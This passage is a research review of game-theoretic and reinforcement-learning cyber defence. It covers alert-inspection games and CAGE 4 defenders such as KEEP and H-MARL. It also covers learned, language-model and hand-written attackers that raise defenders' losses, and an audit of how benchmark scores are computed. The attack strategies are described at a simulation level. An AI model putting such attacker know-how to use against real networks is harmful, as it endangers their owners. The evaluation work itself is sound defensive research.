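Training two programs against each other's latest version may never reach this balance. The defender inspects A, so the attacker learns to use B. The defender then learns to inspect B, the attacker returns to A, and the cycle repeats. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Offensive and Defensive Agents* (Shahid, Ishum and colleagues, 2025) trained one attacker and one defender together on a simulated server with normal traffic and a penalty for blocking normal requests. The defender dominated throughout. However, the attacker needed at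 least 300 requests from one address to break in and lost its progress whenever it changed address, so the defender may have won more because of the game's rules than because it was robust.

### The inspection game

Tong and colleagues deliberately assume a strong attacker. In each period, it sees the false alerts before choosing its attacks, which must stay within its own budget. It also knows the probabilities in the defender's policy and what the defender inspected in earlier periods. It does not know the defender's random draw for the current period, which the defender can make after all the alerts have arrived.

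An attack fails if the defender inspects any of its alerts. Within a type, the defender cannot tell alerts apart, so it picks them at random. If $N_t$ alerts of type $t$ are waiting, the attack raised $S_t$ of them and the defender inspects $\alpha_t$, the attack escapes with probability

$$P(\text{escape}) = \prod_t \frac{\binom{N_t - S_t}{\alpha_t}}{\binom{N_t}{\alpha_t}}$$

Each fraction is the share of possible selections that contain none of the attack's alerts. For an attack with few alerts, this share is close to $(1-\alpha_t/N_t)^{S_t}$.

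The web attack in the experiment raises 6 "bad-unknown" alerts, and normal users raise about 1,600 alerts of the same type in the same half hour. If the defender inspects 200 of the 1,606, the attack escapes with probability $(1-200/1606)^6$, or about 45%. If normal users raise twice as many false alerts, the attack escapes about 68% of the time, and the defender would have to inspect 400 alerts to bring the probability back to 45%.

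Attacks that raise many alerts are much easier to catch. A password-guessing attack in the experiment raises 1,230 alerts among 7,200 false ones. If the defender inspects 20 alerts of that type, the attack escapes only 4% of the time.

### The double oracle loop

To find a good random policy, Tong and colleagues run the full double oracle method, with a pool of policies for each side:

1. Start each pool with a simple policy, such as splitting the budget evenly.
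2. Estimate the defender's score for every pairing of a defender policy with an attacker policy, and find the equilibrium of the small game in which each side can use only its pool. The answer is a probability for each policy.
3. Train a new attacker against the defender's mixture, and a new defender against the attacker's mixture.
4. If neither new policy does appreciably better than the current mixture, stop. Otherwise add the new policies to the pools and return to step 2.

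In the two-type example, suppose the defender's pool contains only "always inspect A" and the attacker's only "always use A". The attacker's best response is to use B. Once that policy joins the attacker's pool, the defender's best response is to inspect B. Both pools now contain both options, and the equilibrium is for the defender to inspect A two-thirds of the time. No new policy beats it, so the loop stops.

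Step 2 is a standard linear program. With $J$ the defender's expected score, as before, and $\sigma$ the probabilities that the defender gives its policies, the program is

$$\max_{\sigma,\,U} U \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{\pi_{\text{def}}} \sigma(\pi_{\text{def}})\, J(\pi_{\text{def}},\pi_{\text{att}}) \ge U \ \text{ for every } \pi_{\text{att}} \text{ in the pool}$$

The probabilities must be non-negative and add up to 1. $U$ is the score the defender can guarantee against every attacker in the pool.

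Step 3 uses reinforcement learning. With the opponent's mixture fixed, each side faces an ordinary learning problem. At the start of each training episode, the program draws one opponent policy from the mixture and keeps it for the whole episode.

The defender can divide 1,000 inspections among seven alert types in more than a quadrillion ways, too many to treat each as a separate action. Its network therefore outputs a share of the budget for each type, and the attacker's network outputs a probability for each attack. Tong and colleagues trained both with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), which trains one network to choose actions and another to estimate how good they are, then adjusts the first towards actions with higher estimates. Training each best response took 500 episodes of 400 steps.

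*Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Moving Target Defense* (2019) notes that the double oracle method is guaranteed to reach the equilibrium of the full game if both sides have finitely many policies. *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games* (2026) adds that the best responses must be exact, which is computationally infeasible in a large network game. The guarantee does not apply to the work of Tong and colleagues because their policies are neural networks with continuous outputs, so there are infinitely many, and their training only approximates a best response.

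In practice, their loop usually stopped in fewer than 15 rounds. But it stops when training fails to find a better attacker, so a weak training run could end it before it reaches a true equilibrium.

### Results on intrusion and fraud data

For the main experiment, Tong and colleagues ran Suricata on CICIDS2017, a public dataset of network traffic recorded in 2017. The normal traffic came from only 10 desktop computers, so they multiplied the average number of false alerts by 100. This gave about 91,800 false alerts of seven types per half-hour period. The defender could inspect 500, 1,000 or 1,500 of them, at most 1.6%. The attacker had 120 minutes to spend on seven attacks, each with its own time requirement and damage score.

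The learned defender's losses were about 50% lower than with a policy that split the budget evenly over the alert types. The even split did much better than Suricata's priorities. The learned defender also did best against two simpler attackers, one that spread its budget evenly over the attacks and one that chose the most damaging attacks first. The defender's performance fell by only about 5% when it misjudged the attacker's budget.

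These are good results, but the comparison policies were weak. The table applies the escape formula to each attack separately, with 1,000 inspections. The last column uses a fixed, hand-chosen split of 600 inspections for "bad-unknown" alerts, 380 for policy violations and 20 for attempted reconnaissance.

| Attack | Cost (minutes) | Damage if missed | Escapes even split | Escapes hand-chosen split |
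|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password guessing | 120 | 3.6 | 0% | 4% |
| Botnet | 60 | 6.0 | 1% | 0% |
| Denial of service | 74 | 4.0 | 42% | 9% |
| Heartbleed | 20 | 3.6 | 63% | 15% |
| Infiltration | 52 | 1.4 | 0% | 0% |
| Port scan | 80 | 1.4 | 0% | 0% |
| Web attack | 62 | 2.7 | 57% | 6% |

Against the even split, the attacker's best choice within 120 minutes is to combine denial of service with Heartbleed, which exploits a bug that leaks a server's memory. The expected damage is about 4.0 per period. Against the hand-chosen split, the best choice is to combine Heartbleed with an infiltration. The infiltration almost always fails, but it adds 862 alerts of the type that Heartbleed triggers, which raises Heartbleed's chance of escaping from 15% to 33%. Even so, the expected damage is about 1.2, 70% less than with the even split.

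The comparison with the learned defender is rough because the trained attacker had to respect its budget only on average, but it suggests that much of the improvement over the even split came from knowing which alert types matter. That requires the escape formula but not a neural network. Learning should help more when the counts change, because a defender that noticed the extra 862 alerts could move inspections to that type, which a fixed split cannot do.

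Tong and colleagues compared their method with two earlier game-theoretic ones, GAIN and RIO, but only on a smaller credit card fraud problem, because neither could handle the intrusion data. GAIN ranks alert types and inspects every alert in the ones it chooses. RIO sets a number of inspections for each type. Both plan for a single period and fix their plan before any alerts arrive. The fraud problem had three attacks, three alert types and about 96 false alerts per period. The learned defender's losses were typically at least 25% lower than those of the alternatives, and GAIN and RIO sometimes did worse than an even split.

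Against an attacker that simply chose the most damaging frauds first, RIO beat the learned defender by 8% with a small inspection budget and by 13% with a large one. An attacker that planned more carefully could raise RIO's losses by nearly 18%, while the learned defender held up well. A company facing mostly unsophisticated fraud might reasonably prefer RIO.

### What the game assumes

The model makes several assumptions that favour the defender:

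- **Inspecting one alert always reveals the attack.** If analysts recognised only half of the real alerts they opened, the web attack would escape about 68% of the time instead of 45%, the same effect as doubling the false alerts. This treats each mistake as independent. An analyst who misjudges one alert from an attack will probably misjudge similar ones too.
- **Every attack raises alerts.** The dataset had eight kinds of attack, and Tong and colleagues removed the one that raised none. The reported losses therefore leave out the attacks that no inspection policy can catch.
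- **Each attack always looks the same.** The attacker can choose which attacks to launch but cannot make them quieter. A web attack that raised 3 alerts instead of 6 would escape about 67% of the time with 200 inspections.
- **The number of false alerts is steady.** With Poisson counts, the 7,200 false reconnaissance alerts vary by only about 85 from period to period. Password guessing adds 1,230, which is more than 14 standard deviations. The counts alone would reveal this attack in the simulator, but not on a network where a software update can cause a surge of the same size.
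- **Alerts expire.** Tong and colleagues describe older alerts as open to later inspection, but their equations count only new alerts in each period. A real backlog would make the defender's planning harder.

Assuming that the attacker knows everything makes the test harder for the defender. But the attacker used in the test came from the same training method as the defender, so any attack that DDPG has trouble finding would be missing from both the training and the test.

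### A better learner for the same game

That problem makes a follow-up harder to interpret. In *SAC-AP*, Chavali, Gupta and Saxena (2022) kept the game, the datasets and the double oracle loop, but replaced DDPG with soft actor-critic, which adds a bonus for unpredictable actions so that the agent explores more. On the intrusion data, the defender's losses were 21% lower than with DDPG when it could inspect 500 alerts, 17% lower with 1,000 and 5% lower with 1,500. The largest gain, 30%, came when the defender overestimated the attacker's budget. On the fraud data, the gains ranged from 3% to 21%.

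A zero-sum game has only one equilibrium value, so if two methods give different losses for the same game, at least one has not found the equilibrium. The new defenders may be better, but the new attackers may instead be worse, which would also lower the reported losses. Testing each method's defenders against the other's attackers would show which explanation is right, but Chavali and colleagues report no such test.

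### Deciding when to act

The game can also be about timing. In Hammar and Stadler's earlier model, the defender chooses when to act. *Learning Security Strategies through Game Play and Optimal Stopping* (Hammar and Stadler, 2022) extends that model to an attacker that chooses when to start and end an intrusion. Waiting gives the defender more evidence, but the attacker can now leave before the evidence builds up.

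They train the two sides by fictitious self-play, in which each side repeatedly learns a best response to the average of the opponent's past strategies. Averaging discourages the endless switching in the two-type example. They also prove that best responses have a threshold form, so the program only has to learn a few numbers, which are easier to inspect than a neural network's weights.

The simulator used statistics from an emulated computer system, and Hammar and Stadler tested the learned strategies on that system. In *Learning Near-Optimal Intrusion Responses Against Dynamic Attackers* (Hammar and Stadler, 2023), their algorithm outperformed a leading alternative for the same game. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025), a thesis that includes this work, reports that the strategies were effective on a virtual copy of the system. Testing on an emulated system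 is more realistic than replaying a dataset, but this defender decides only when to act, whereas Tong and colleagues' defender must divide its time among thousands of alerts.

### Larger networks and more algorithms

Response defenders have far more possible actions. A defender that can act on any combination of 20 machines has over a million choices at each step. *CyGym* (2025) uses a search that builds up a combination gradually, guided by a neural network that estimates the value of each choice.

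Palmer, Swaby and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of Autonomous Cyber-Defence Agents*, evaluated response defenders using the double oracle method with two changes. First, they sped up each best response with potential-based reward shaping. The designer chooses a function $\Phi(s)$ that scores how good a state is, such as minus the number of compromised machines, and adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward at each step. Over a long episode these additions cancel out, leaving only $-\Phi(s_0)$, which the agent's actions cannot affect. The agent gets feedback sooner, but the best policy stays the same. Second, they let several learning algorithms propose best responses in the same round, so the result depends less on the weaknesses of any one algorithm.

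*AI vs. AI* (Miles, 2024), a poster by one of Palmer's co-authors, gives results for a method of this kind from the defence company BAE Systems. The results are measured by exploitability, which is how much more an attacker gains by switching from its current strategy to the best response that training can find. Exploitability fell from 39.52 to −12.50 on the second CAGE Challenge and from 0.01938 to 0.0036 on PrimAITE, a drop of 81% on the latter.

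A true best response can never do worse than the attacker's current strategy, because the attacker could keep that strategy. The value of −12.50 means that the newly trained attacker did worse than the attackers already in the pool, so the training did not find the best response. Miles takes the value as the desired outcome, with the attacker unable to win, but the defender's true exploitability is at least zero and could be much higher.

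Computing time is another limit. With 15 policies on each side there are 225 pairings, and the simulator has to run each one many times to estimate its score. Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games*, simulate only the pairings most likely to affect the equilibrium and predict the rest with a learned model. They prove that if $\Delta_{ij}$ is the error in the defender's score for its policy $i$ against attacker policy $j$, and $q_j$ is the probability that the attacker's equilibrium strategy gives to $j$, then the most the defender could gain by switching to another policy in its pool is

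$$2\max_i \sum_j |\Delta_{ij}|\, q_j$$

plus any error in solving the small game. If the attacker never uses policy $j$, then $q_j = 0$ and errors in that column do not matter. The standard bound is twice the largest error anywhere in the table. In their tests on artificial games, the new bounds were four to six times tighter, and on two cyber-defence simulators the method gave the least exploitable equilibria when simulation time was scarcest. But the bound covers only policies already in the pools. An attacker that training never produced could still do more damage.

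### Do the defenders cope with unfamiliar attackers?

In *PoolFlip*, Cadet, Boboila and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in a much simpler game, where an attacker and a defender compete for control of one machine over 100 steps. A player earns 1 point for each step it holds the machine, loses 2 points for taking control, and loses 1 for checking who holds it. The pool contained five scripted attackers, some that acted on a fixed schedule and some that checked the machine before acting.

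Cadet and colleagues trained one defender against five attackers in turn, and others against mixtures of all five. Some mixtures gave more weight to the attackers that were hardest to keep from controlling the machine. The table shows average scores against the original five and against seven variants with different timing that were not used in training.

| Training | Five training attackers | Seven unseen variants | Hardest unseen variant |
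|---|---|---|---|
| One attacker after another | 23.2 | 14.2 | −19.0 |
| Even mixture | 25.8 | 27.2 | −11.0 |
| Weighted mixture, target of 50% control | 31.1 | 32.3 | 4.2 |
| Weighted mixture, target of 70% control | 27.4 | 20.1 | −12.4 |

For comparison, the best scripted defender averaged 13.8 on the training attackers, and defenders trained separately for each attacker averaged 40.0. The best defender trained on a mixture scored more than twice as much on the unseen variants as the one trained on a sequence. The weighting made a large difference, however, and the defender with the 70% target did worse on unseen variants than the one trained on an even mixture.

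The unseen variants were also mostly easier. Six of the seven acted less often than the attackers in training, and the seventh attacked in bursts twice as long. Every defender scored lowest against the longer bursts. The best one's score fell from 27.1 against the original bursts to 4.2. Nobody trained a defender specifically for this variant, so it is unclear how high a score was possible. The defenders did best against attackers whose intervals were multiples of four steps, a common interval in training. The defender with the 70% target scored 47.2 against an attacker that acted every eight steps, but 4.2 against one that acted every six.

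None of these attackers learned, and the game has no false alerts, because a check always shows who controls the machine. When Cadet and colleagues added earlier versions of the trained agent to the pool and greatly reduced the penalty for each check, the agent's scores against the scripted attackers fell. The agent had adapted to beating copies of itself, and matches between two versions ended in a stalemate, with both sides repeatedly checking and retaking the machine.

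## Testing defenders against attackers that adapt

On simulated networks larger than PoolFlip's single machine, researchers usually train and test a defender against the same scripted attacker. The standard CAGE 4 test averages the score over 100 episodes of 500 steps each.

The standard attack script assigns each machine the attacker has found to one of nine states, most of which are steps from known to fully controlled. Each state has its own fixed probabilities for the attacker's next move. Episodes differ because the moves are random and the simulator generates a new layout each time, but a good score shows only that the defender can handle an attacker that follows those probabilities.

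### KEEP and H-MARL

Most tests with harder attackers use KEEP and H-MARL because, as Rice and colleagues point out, these are the only CAGE 4 defenders with public code and trained weights.

*Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (King, Bowman and Huang, 2025) describes the design of KEEP, which treats the network as a graph with machines as nodes and connections as edges. For each machine, a neural network computes a list of numbers from the features of the machine and its neighbours, and adds a summary of the whole network. One shared function then turns each machine's numbers into a probability for every action on that machine. The design doesn't depend on how many machines there are or how the simulator numbers them. An alternative design that read the machines in a fixed order scored −57 on the second CAGE Challenge, close to the best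 entries, but −1,951 when King and colleagues changed the numbering, about as bad as acting at random. For CAGE 4, they trained five copies of KEEP with PPO, one for each part of the network that a defending agent protects.

*Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Network Defense* (2024) presents H-MARL, which splits the defender's job into sub-tasks, such as investigating machines and recovering them, and trains a policy for each. A master policy decides which of these acts. In the Expert version, the master is a hand-written rule that switches an agent from investigation to recovery when the agent finds malicious files on a machine. In the Meta version, the master is learned. H-MARL also keeps a record of each alert until a recovery action deals with it, which Nyberg and Johnson's defender could not do, but this record includes false alerts from users.

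KEEP placed fifth of 14 in the competition with a score of −194, while the winner scored −114. King and colleagues call KEEP the best entry that did not rely on heuristics, so the four entries above it probably all used some hand-written rules. H-MARL Expert, which came out after the competition, scored −130. A team that never acts scores about −6,593, so both defenders prevent at least 97% of that loss against the standard scripted attacker.

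### Changing the script

Even a simple change to a scripted attacker can defeat a defender. King and colleagues slowed the second CAGE Challenge's two scripted attackers, one exploring and one direct, by giving them a 50% chance of doing nothing each turn. One of the competition's top two defenders, from a Cardiff team, has a specialist policy for each script and a rule for guessing which script it faces. Against the slowed exploring attacker, it chose the wrong specialist, and its score was up to 1,982% worse. Its usual score against that attacker was −6 to −17, depending on the length of the episode, so it probably lost at most 350 points, which is still a serious failure against an attacker that acted half as often. King and colleagues' graph-based defender scored about the same as before against the slowed exploring attacker and 50% better against the slowed direct one.

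Other changes make the test easier. Rice and colleagues ran KEEP against eight more scripted attackers, most of which concentrate on one part of the network. Seven did less damage than the standard script. KEEP scored between −99 and −166 against them, compared with −187 against the standard script in the same setup. It scored −206 against the eighth, but the gap between −206 and −187 is not much larger than chance variation between runs. A researcher who had tested only these eight could have reported that KEEP was robust to unfamiliar attackers. As in Nyberg and Johnson's comparison, the result depends heavily on which attackers the researcher picks.

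### Trident

*Trident*, from August 2026, replaces that choice with training. A small language model writes a plan for the attacker, a second model turns the plan into a program, and the simulator runs the program against a frozen defender for a whole episode. The first model then receives a reward based on the episode's logs. In CAGE 4, the program replaces only the standard script's probabilities, its priorities among machines and its handling of new observations. The trained attackers therefore have the same moves as the script but differ in when and where they use them.

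The team trained a separate attacker against each of five defenders, four in CAGE 4 and one in CyberWheel, another simulator, which was set up with 15 machines. For comparison, they also used PPO to train an ordinary reinforcement-learning attacker that chooses one move at a time. Each CAGE 4 score is the average of 500 episodes of 500 steps, repeated in three independent runs. The CyberWheel scores use 188 episodes of 100 steps. Lower scores mean a more successful attacker.

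| Defender | Standard script | PPO attacker | Trident | Fall from script to Trident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KEEP, retrained by the Trident team | −202 | −311 | −2,084 | 930% |
| H-MARL Expert | −133 | −272 | −850 | 541% |
| A second H-MARL variant | −941 | −315 | −2,242 | 138% |
| Five independent PPO agents | −171 | −262 | −1,717 | 903% |
| CyberWheel's PPO defender | 4,575 | −66 | 36 | 99% |

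Every CAGE 4 defender did much worse against Trident than against the scripted attacker. The PPO attacker trained for 4 million simulator steps, compared with Trident's 1.2 million, so lack of practice does not explain its weaker results. Training the language model also helped. The same model without training increased the CAGE 4 defenders' losses by 183% on average, and GPT-4o, a much larger model, increased them by 49%.

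Trident's headline figure is an average loss of 628%, compared with 36% for the PPO attacker. These are averages of percentages, and a percentage is large when the starting loss is small. H-MARL Expert's 717 extra points lost to Trident count as a 541% loss, while the second H-MARL variant's 1,301 count as 138%. The 36% is also misleading because three defenders lost between 91 and 139 points more to the PPO attacker than to the script, but the second H-MARL variant lost 626 fewer. On average, the four defenders lost 362 points to the script, 290 to the PPO attacker and 1,723 to Trident, so measured in points, the PPO attacker was weaker than the script and Trident was nearly five times as damaging as the script.

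In CyberWheel, the defender earns points when the attacker falls for its decoys, so its score can be positive. An attacker could push that score towards zero just by avoiding the decoys, whatever it did to real servers. The fall from 4,575 to 36 is therefore weaker evidence of harm than the falls in CAGE 4. The PPO attacker did slightly better than Trident, but the gap of about 100 points is small compared with the starting score of 4,575.

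The four CAGE 4 defenders rank in the same order under the script and Trident, with H-MARL Expert first and the second H-MARL variant last. With only four defenders, that could be luck, but it suggests that the usual test may be better at ranking defenders than at estimating how much they would lose.

### Counting compromised machines

Some studies report the attacker's success rate instead of the defender's score. *A Red Teaming Framework for Evaluating Robustness of AI-enabled Security Orchestration* (Shaikh, Bastian and Shah, May 2026) presents a framework meant for testing the automated response systems that companies use, though the experiments took place in CAGE 4. A frozen language model sets the attacker's goals about every 20 steps, and a policy trained with PPO chooses each move. The attacker succeeded in an episode if it compromised at least one machine through its own actions.

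In 200 episodes against H-MARL Expert, four versions of this hybrid succeeded 91% to 100% of the time. Of 14 language models working alone, eight never succeeded and the best succeeded 30% of the time. All were open models with at most 70 billion parameters, so stronger models might do better. The PPO policy working alone never succeeded, because it settled into repeating one scanning action. Its reward was designed for the hybrid and the team did not adjust it, so the 0% reflects that reward at least as much as the method.

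Compromising one machine in 500 steps is an easy standard for an attacker to meet. In Rice and colleagues' record of KEEP against the standard script, an attacker was present on 19% of the defended machines at a typical step, even though KEEP's score was good. The May study did not include the standard script, so we can't tell from it whether the 100% success rate against H-MARL is worse than H-MARL's result would be in the usual test.

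*No One Architecture Fits All* (Shaikh, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping team, used a stricter measure, whether the attacker disrupted at least one machine. It compared attackers made of two PPO policies, one planning and one acting, with attackers made of two language models. The table shows the best of three versions of each type of attacker. Each version ran for 200 episodes against learned defenders that the team kept fixed.

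| Network | PPO attacker | Language-model attacker |
|---|---|---|
| CAGE 4, against H-MARL | 78.5% | 18.0% |
| CyberWheel, 100 machines | 81.0% | 50.5% |
| CyberWheel, 1,010 machines | 0.0% | 55.0% |

On the largest network, the defender never failed against PPO attackers but failed in more than half the episodes against the other kind, so testing only with PPO attackers would have missed these failures. That network also had no links between its parts, so the attacker could not leave the part where it started, and the PPO attackers rarely gained full control of a machine there. Size alone may therefore not explain the reversal.

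Across these studies, PPO attackers with different rewards and designs ranged from useless against H-MARL to disrupting it in most episodes.

### A hand-written attacker

An attacker can do this much damage without learning. Rice and colleagues wrote one by hand, called Wrecker. It has the same moves as the standard script but different probabilities, so it spends more of its turns on actions that lower the defenders' scores and returns more often to machines it already controls. They ran it for 100 episodes against the released versions of both defenders. KEEP's score fell from −187 to −1,116 and H-MARL Expert's from −136 to −843, about six times the usual loss for each.

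H-MARL's score of −843 is almost the same as the −850 it got against Trident. Both teams used the same released weights, so on this defender a person who understood the scoring did about as well as a trained language model. Trident did nearly twice as much damage to KEEP as Wrecker did, but it attacked a retrained version of KEEP, so that comparison is less exact.

Rice and colleagues also built attackers between the standard script and Wrecker. They first changed only the probabilities of the moves, then made the attacker increasingly favor machines it already controlled when picking its next target.

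| Attacker | Weight on machines already controlled | KEEP's score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard script | None, random choice | −187 |
| New move probabilities only | None, random choice | −317 |
| Added weight | 4% | −325 |
| Added weight | 16% | −539 |
| Added weight | 32% | −773 |
| Added weight | 48% | −928 |
| Wrecker | 64% | −1,116 |

The new move probabilities account for 129 of the 928 extra points (14%), and the choice of target accounts for the rest. The loss grows fairly steadily with the weight, without the sudden jump that a single blind spot in KEEP's policy might cause.

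### Why the losses grow so much

The simulator's scoring explains part of the drop. In CAGE 4, the defender keeps losing points for a compromised machine until it cleans that machine. Suppose an attacker knows of 50 machines and controls 9 of them. If it picks targets at random, it spends 18% of its turns on the machines it controls. If it spends 64% of its turns on them instead, it has 3.6 times as many chances to do damage there, even if the defender cleans machines as fast as before. KEEP's loss in the last row of the table is 3.5 times its loss in the second row. The real number of controlled machines varies, so the match may be partly coincidence, but the calculation shows that the score can fall a lot without the attacker outwitting the defender.

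A defender can lose much less than this in the simulator. Rice and colleagues wrote a rule that uses the true list of compromised machines and resets each one at most once every 30 steps. Against Wrecker it scored −275, about a quarter of KEEP's loss. KEEP leaves intruders in place longer than it would need to if it had the same information.

No real defender has that information. In a second experiment, Rice and colleagues let a hand-written supervisor overrule KEEP up to 77 times per episode. KEEP's score against Wrecker improved by 241 points when the supervisor could see the true state of the network, but by only 35 points, about the size of chance variation, when it had just the alerts and other observations that the defending agents receive. The simulator ignored many orders from both versions of the supervisor because the agents were busy, so neither figure is an upper limit on what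 a supervisor could add. Still, the gap suggests that much of the loss comes from not knowing which alerts are real.

The defenders' training probably made this worse. In the earlier example, where acting on a false alert loses 1 point and missing a real one loses 12, the threshold for acting was 7.7%. If an attacker does six times as much damage with each machine it holds, the 12 becomes 72 and the threshold drops to 1.4%. A frozen defender keeps the old threshold, so it ignores many alerts it should now act on. But acting on alerts right at 1.4% would interrupt about 72 users for every intruder caught, which would be a terrible policy against the standard script.

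Training fitted the defenders to an attacker that wastes many of its turns, but they are not weak in general. Wrecker is an untested type of attacker only in a narrow sense, because it uses no new techniques, unlike the attacker that Potteiger and colleagues used to get past KEEP.

### Training against the harder attackers

Rice and colleagues tried to repair KEEP by continuing its training against Wrecker, the attacker that had beaten it. They did this in three separate runs and tested each result three times. The average improvements were 26, 72 and 109 points, small compared with a loss of more than 1,100. They did the same with the attacker that puts 32% of the weight on machines it controls. One run improved KEEP by 70 points, and the other two made it worse by 52 and 124.

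These results are much less encouraging than those of Potteiger and colleagues, whose retrained KEEP stopped its attacker completely, or of Shah and colleagues, whose retrained staffing policy resisted every new attacker they tried. The tasks differ, and Rice and colleagues kept the original learning rates, so longer or better-tuned training might do more. But if the alerts contain too little information to find the intruder, more training can only teach the defender to reset more machines on weak evidence.

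Training against Wrecker alone would also replace one fixed attacker with another, which the double oracle method is designed to avoid. *Trident* suggests that its attackers could help train stronger defenders in a similar cycle, but it kept every defender frozen. Neither *Trident* nor Rice and colleagues trained a CAGE 4 defender against a growing pool of attackers.

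## Checking what a benchmark score measures

Most of the evidence on KEEP, H-MARL and the attackers that beat them is CAGE 4 scores. These scores support conclusions about security only if a lower score means a worse-protected network. To test this, Rice and colleagues reran the two released defenders, logged every step, and then changed one thing at a time to see what affected the score.

The official evaluation script records too little for such an audit. It logs the agents' actions and observations and each episode's total reward, but not the reward per step or which machines the attacker actually controls. The public leaderboard kept only each entry's average score, according to TTCP. The team therefore wrote its own logger. It also compared its results with the published scores to check that it was running the same defenders as everyone else. KEEP averaged −191 over four runs of 100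 episodes, against a published −194, and H-MARL Expert averaged −131, against −130. This confirmed that the published scores were accurate.

### Orders that never run

Many defensive actions in CAGE 4 keep an agent busy for several steps; Restore takes five. TTCP instructs agents to wait for one action to finish before starting another but does not document what happens if they don't. If an agent orders a Restore on one laptop at step 10, it is busy until step 14. If it then orders a Restore on another laptop at step 12, the simulator discards the second order without an error message, logs the agent as asleep for that step, and still deducts a point for the Restore.

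The standard observation does not include whether an agent is busy, so a defender that relies on it has to keep track of its own actions. KEEP and H-MARL do not need to, because code outside their neural networks reads the busy signal directly from the simulator and holds back new orders while an agent is busy. Rice and colleagues switched off this check and reran both defenders against the standard attacker.

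| Defender | Score with the check | Score without it | Restores sent to busy agents, per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| KEEP | −187.3 | −286.9 | 102.6 |
| H-MARL Expert | −136.4 | −282.4 | 146.0 |

H-MARL took the same actions on the network with and without the check in all 100 episodes, yet its loss more than doubled. Without their checks, the two defenders would be 4.5 points apart instead of 50.9, so a small piece of code that involves no learning has a large effect on the comparison.

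The check also matters during training. The team trained four pairs of KEEP defenders from scratch, with the check on for only one defender in each pair. The defenders trained without it were ahead in all four pairs after 100 rounds, but behind in all four from 200 rounds on. At 400 rounds they averaged −708, compared with −458 for those trained with the check, even with the check switched on for the test. KEEP's released training code skips the steps on which an agent is busy, but its published recipe leaves this out.

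Other teams may have lost points this way without noticing. The audit did not test a defender trained on the standard observation alone, but it cites a language-model defender that Castro and colleagues tested in 2025. They grouped 499 of its decisions by theme. In one group of 101, the agent ordered an Analyse while it was still setting up a decoy, and the simulator discards any order given during that time.

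Dropped orders also misled Rice and colleagues. For the first month, their hand-written supervisor sent Restores to agents whether or not they were busy, and H-MARL's agents were busy more often than KEEP's. Against Wrecker, an attacker the team wrote by hand, the supervisor recovered 49% of KEEP's extra losses but only 14% of H-MARL's. The team took this to mean that H-MARL was harder to steer from outside. When the supervisor waited until an agent was free, the shares were 67% and 59%, and the remaining difference could be chance.

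Penalising a defender for an action that was never carried out has no equivalent in a real security centre. Hicks and colleagues call such quirks simulator artefacts, and warn that an agent trained on them may do very well in the simulator but behave unpredictably on a real network.

### What a Restore costs

Each restore that runs also takes one point off the defender's score. Against the standard attacker, KEEP orders 77.5 restores per episode, and this penalty makes up 41.4% of its loss. H-MARL orders 37.2, and the penalty makes up 27.3% of its loss. H-MARL loses 50.9 fewer points than KEEP, and 40.3 of those points come from ordering fewer restores.

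Someone who compared the two scores would probably conclude that H-MARL is much better at keeping intruders out. Most of its lead comes from ordering about half as many Restores. If the charge is $k$ points and neither defender changes its behaviour, the scores are

$$\text{KEEP} = -109.9 - 77.5k, \qquad \text{H-MARL} = -99.2 - 37.2k$$

The gap is 11 points at $k=0$, 51 at the actual value of 1, and would be 212 at 5. Defenders trained with a different penalty would learn to restore more or less often, so these figures don't predict the gap they would produce. They still show that the size of the gap depends largely on a number the designers chose.

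A note in the code describes the one-point deduction as a penalty for downtime. But the simulator already deducts points for the work users lose during a reset, so this penalty partly counts the same harm twice.

The charge matters much less against Wrecker, a more damaging attacker, where it makes up 6.6% of KEEP's loss and 4.9% of H-MARL's. The score against Wrecker therefore mostly reflects damage by the attacker, and depends far less than the standard score on how sparingly a defender uses Restore.

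### How much of a score is chance

Like other PPO policies, KEEP picks its actions partly at random. The official script fixes the random numbers that set up each network but not the ones that pick KEEP's actions, so running the same command twice gives two different scores. When Rice and colleagues ran the same KEEP policy four times on the same 100 scenarios, it scored −183.5, −187.3, −196.1 and −198.4.

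The best and worst of these scores differ by 14.9 points, although the defender did not change. The top two entries on the CAGE 4 leaderboard differ by 4.65 points.

To measure the role of chance, the team compared how much results vary from one scenario to another with how much they vary when KEEP replays the same scenario. The standard deviations were 21.0 and 59.4 points. KEEP's own random choices, and the different events they set off, therefore account for

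$$\frac{59.4^2}{59.4^2 + 21.0^2} \approx 88.9\%$$

of the variance in a single episode's result. The estimate is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 72% to nearly 100%, and a few very changeable scenarios push it up.

An average over 100 episodes has a standard error of about 6.3 points. The difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 8.9, so a gap of 4.65 could easily be due to chance. If the leading entries are as variable as KEEP, each would need roughly 1,400 episodes for a gap that small to reach the usual 5% significance level. The gap of 50.9 between KEEP and H-MARL is far too large to be due to chance.

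Testing both defenders on the same scenarios is good practice, but it removes only the variation between scenarios, which here is about a ninth of the total.

The score also depends on how the tester runs the policy. If KEEP always takes its most probable action instead of sampling from its action probabilities, it scores −552 with the same weights, nearly three times its usual loss. The leaderboard does not show which method its entries used.

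Training adds more variation. After repairing faults in the released training code, the team trained KEEP from scratch with three different random seeds and tested each version in four runs of 100 episodes. The three versions averaged −317, −219 and −190. The released version averaged −191, close to the best. Two of the three were still improving when training stopped, so some of the spread may reflect slow learning. Still, the best and worst differ by 127 points, more than twice the difference between KEEP and H-MARL. The score of a single released defender is therefore weak evidence that one design is better than another.

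### Which Restores were justified

The score includes a point for every Restore, needed or not, so some researchers also report precision, the share of clean-up actions that were justified. Precision depends on what counts as justified, and Rice and colleagues compared two definitions on the same KEEP episodes.

One definition uses the network's true state and counts a Restore as correct if the attacker was on the machine in the step before the Restore finished. 45.6% of KEEP's Restores were correct. A machine picked at random from those KEEP protects would have had an attacker on it 18.9% of the time, so KEEP chooses much better than chance. The definition is slightly generous because it checks the machine three steps after the defender's decision. If the attacker breaks in during those steps, it counts the Restore as correct even though the machine was clean when the defender chose to restore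 it.

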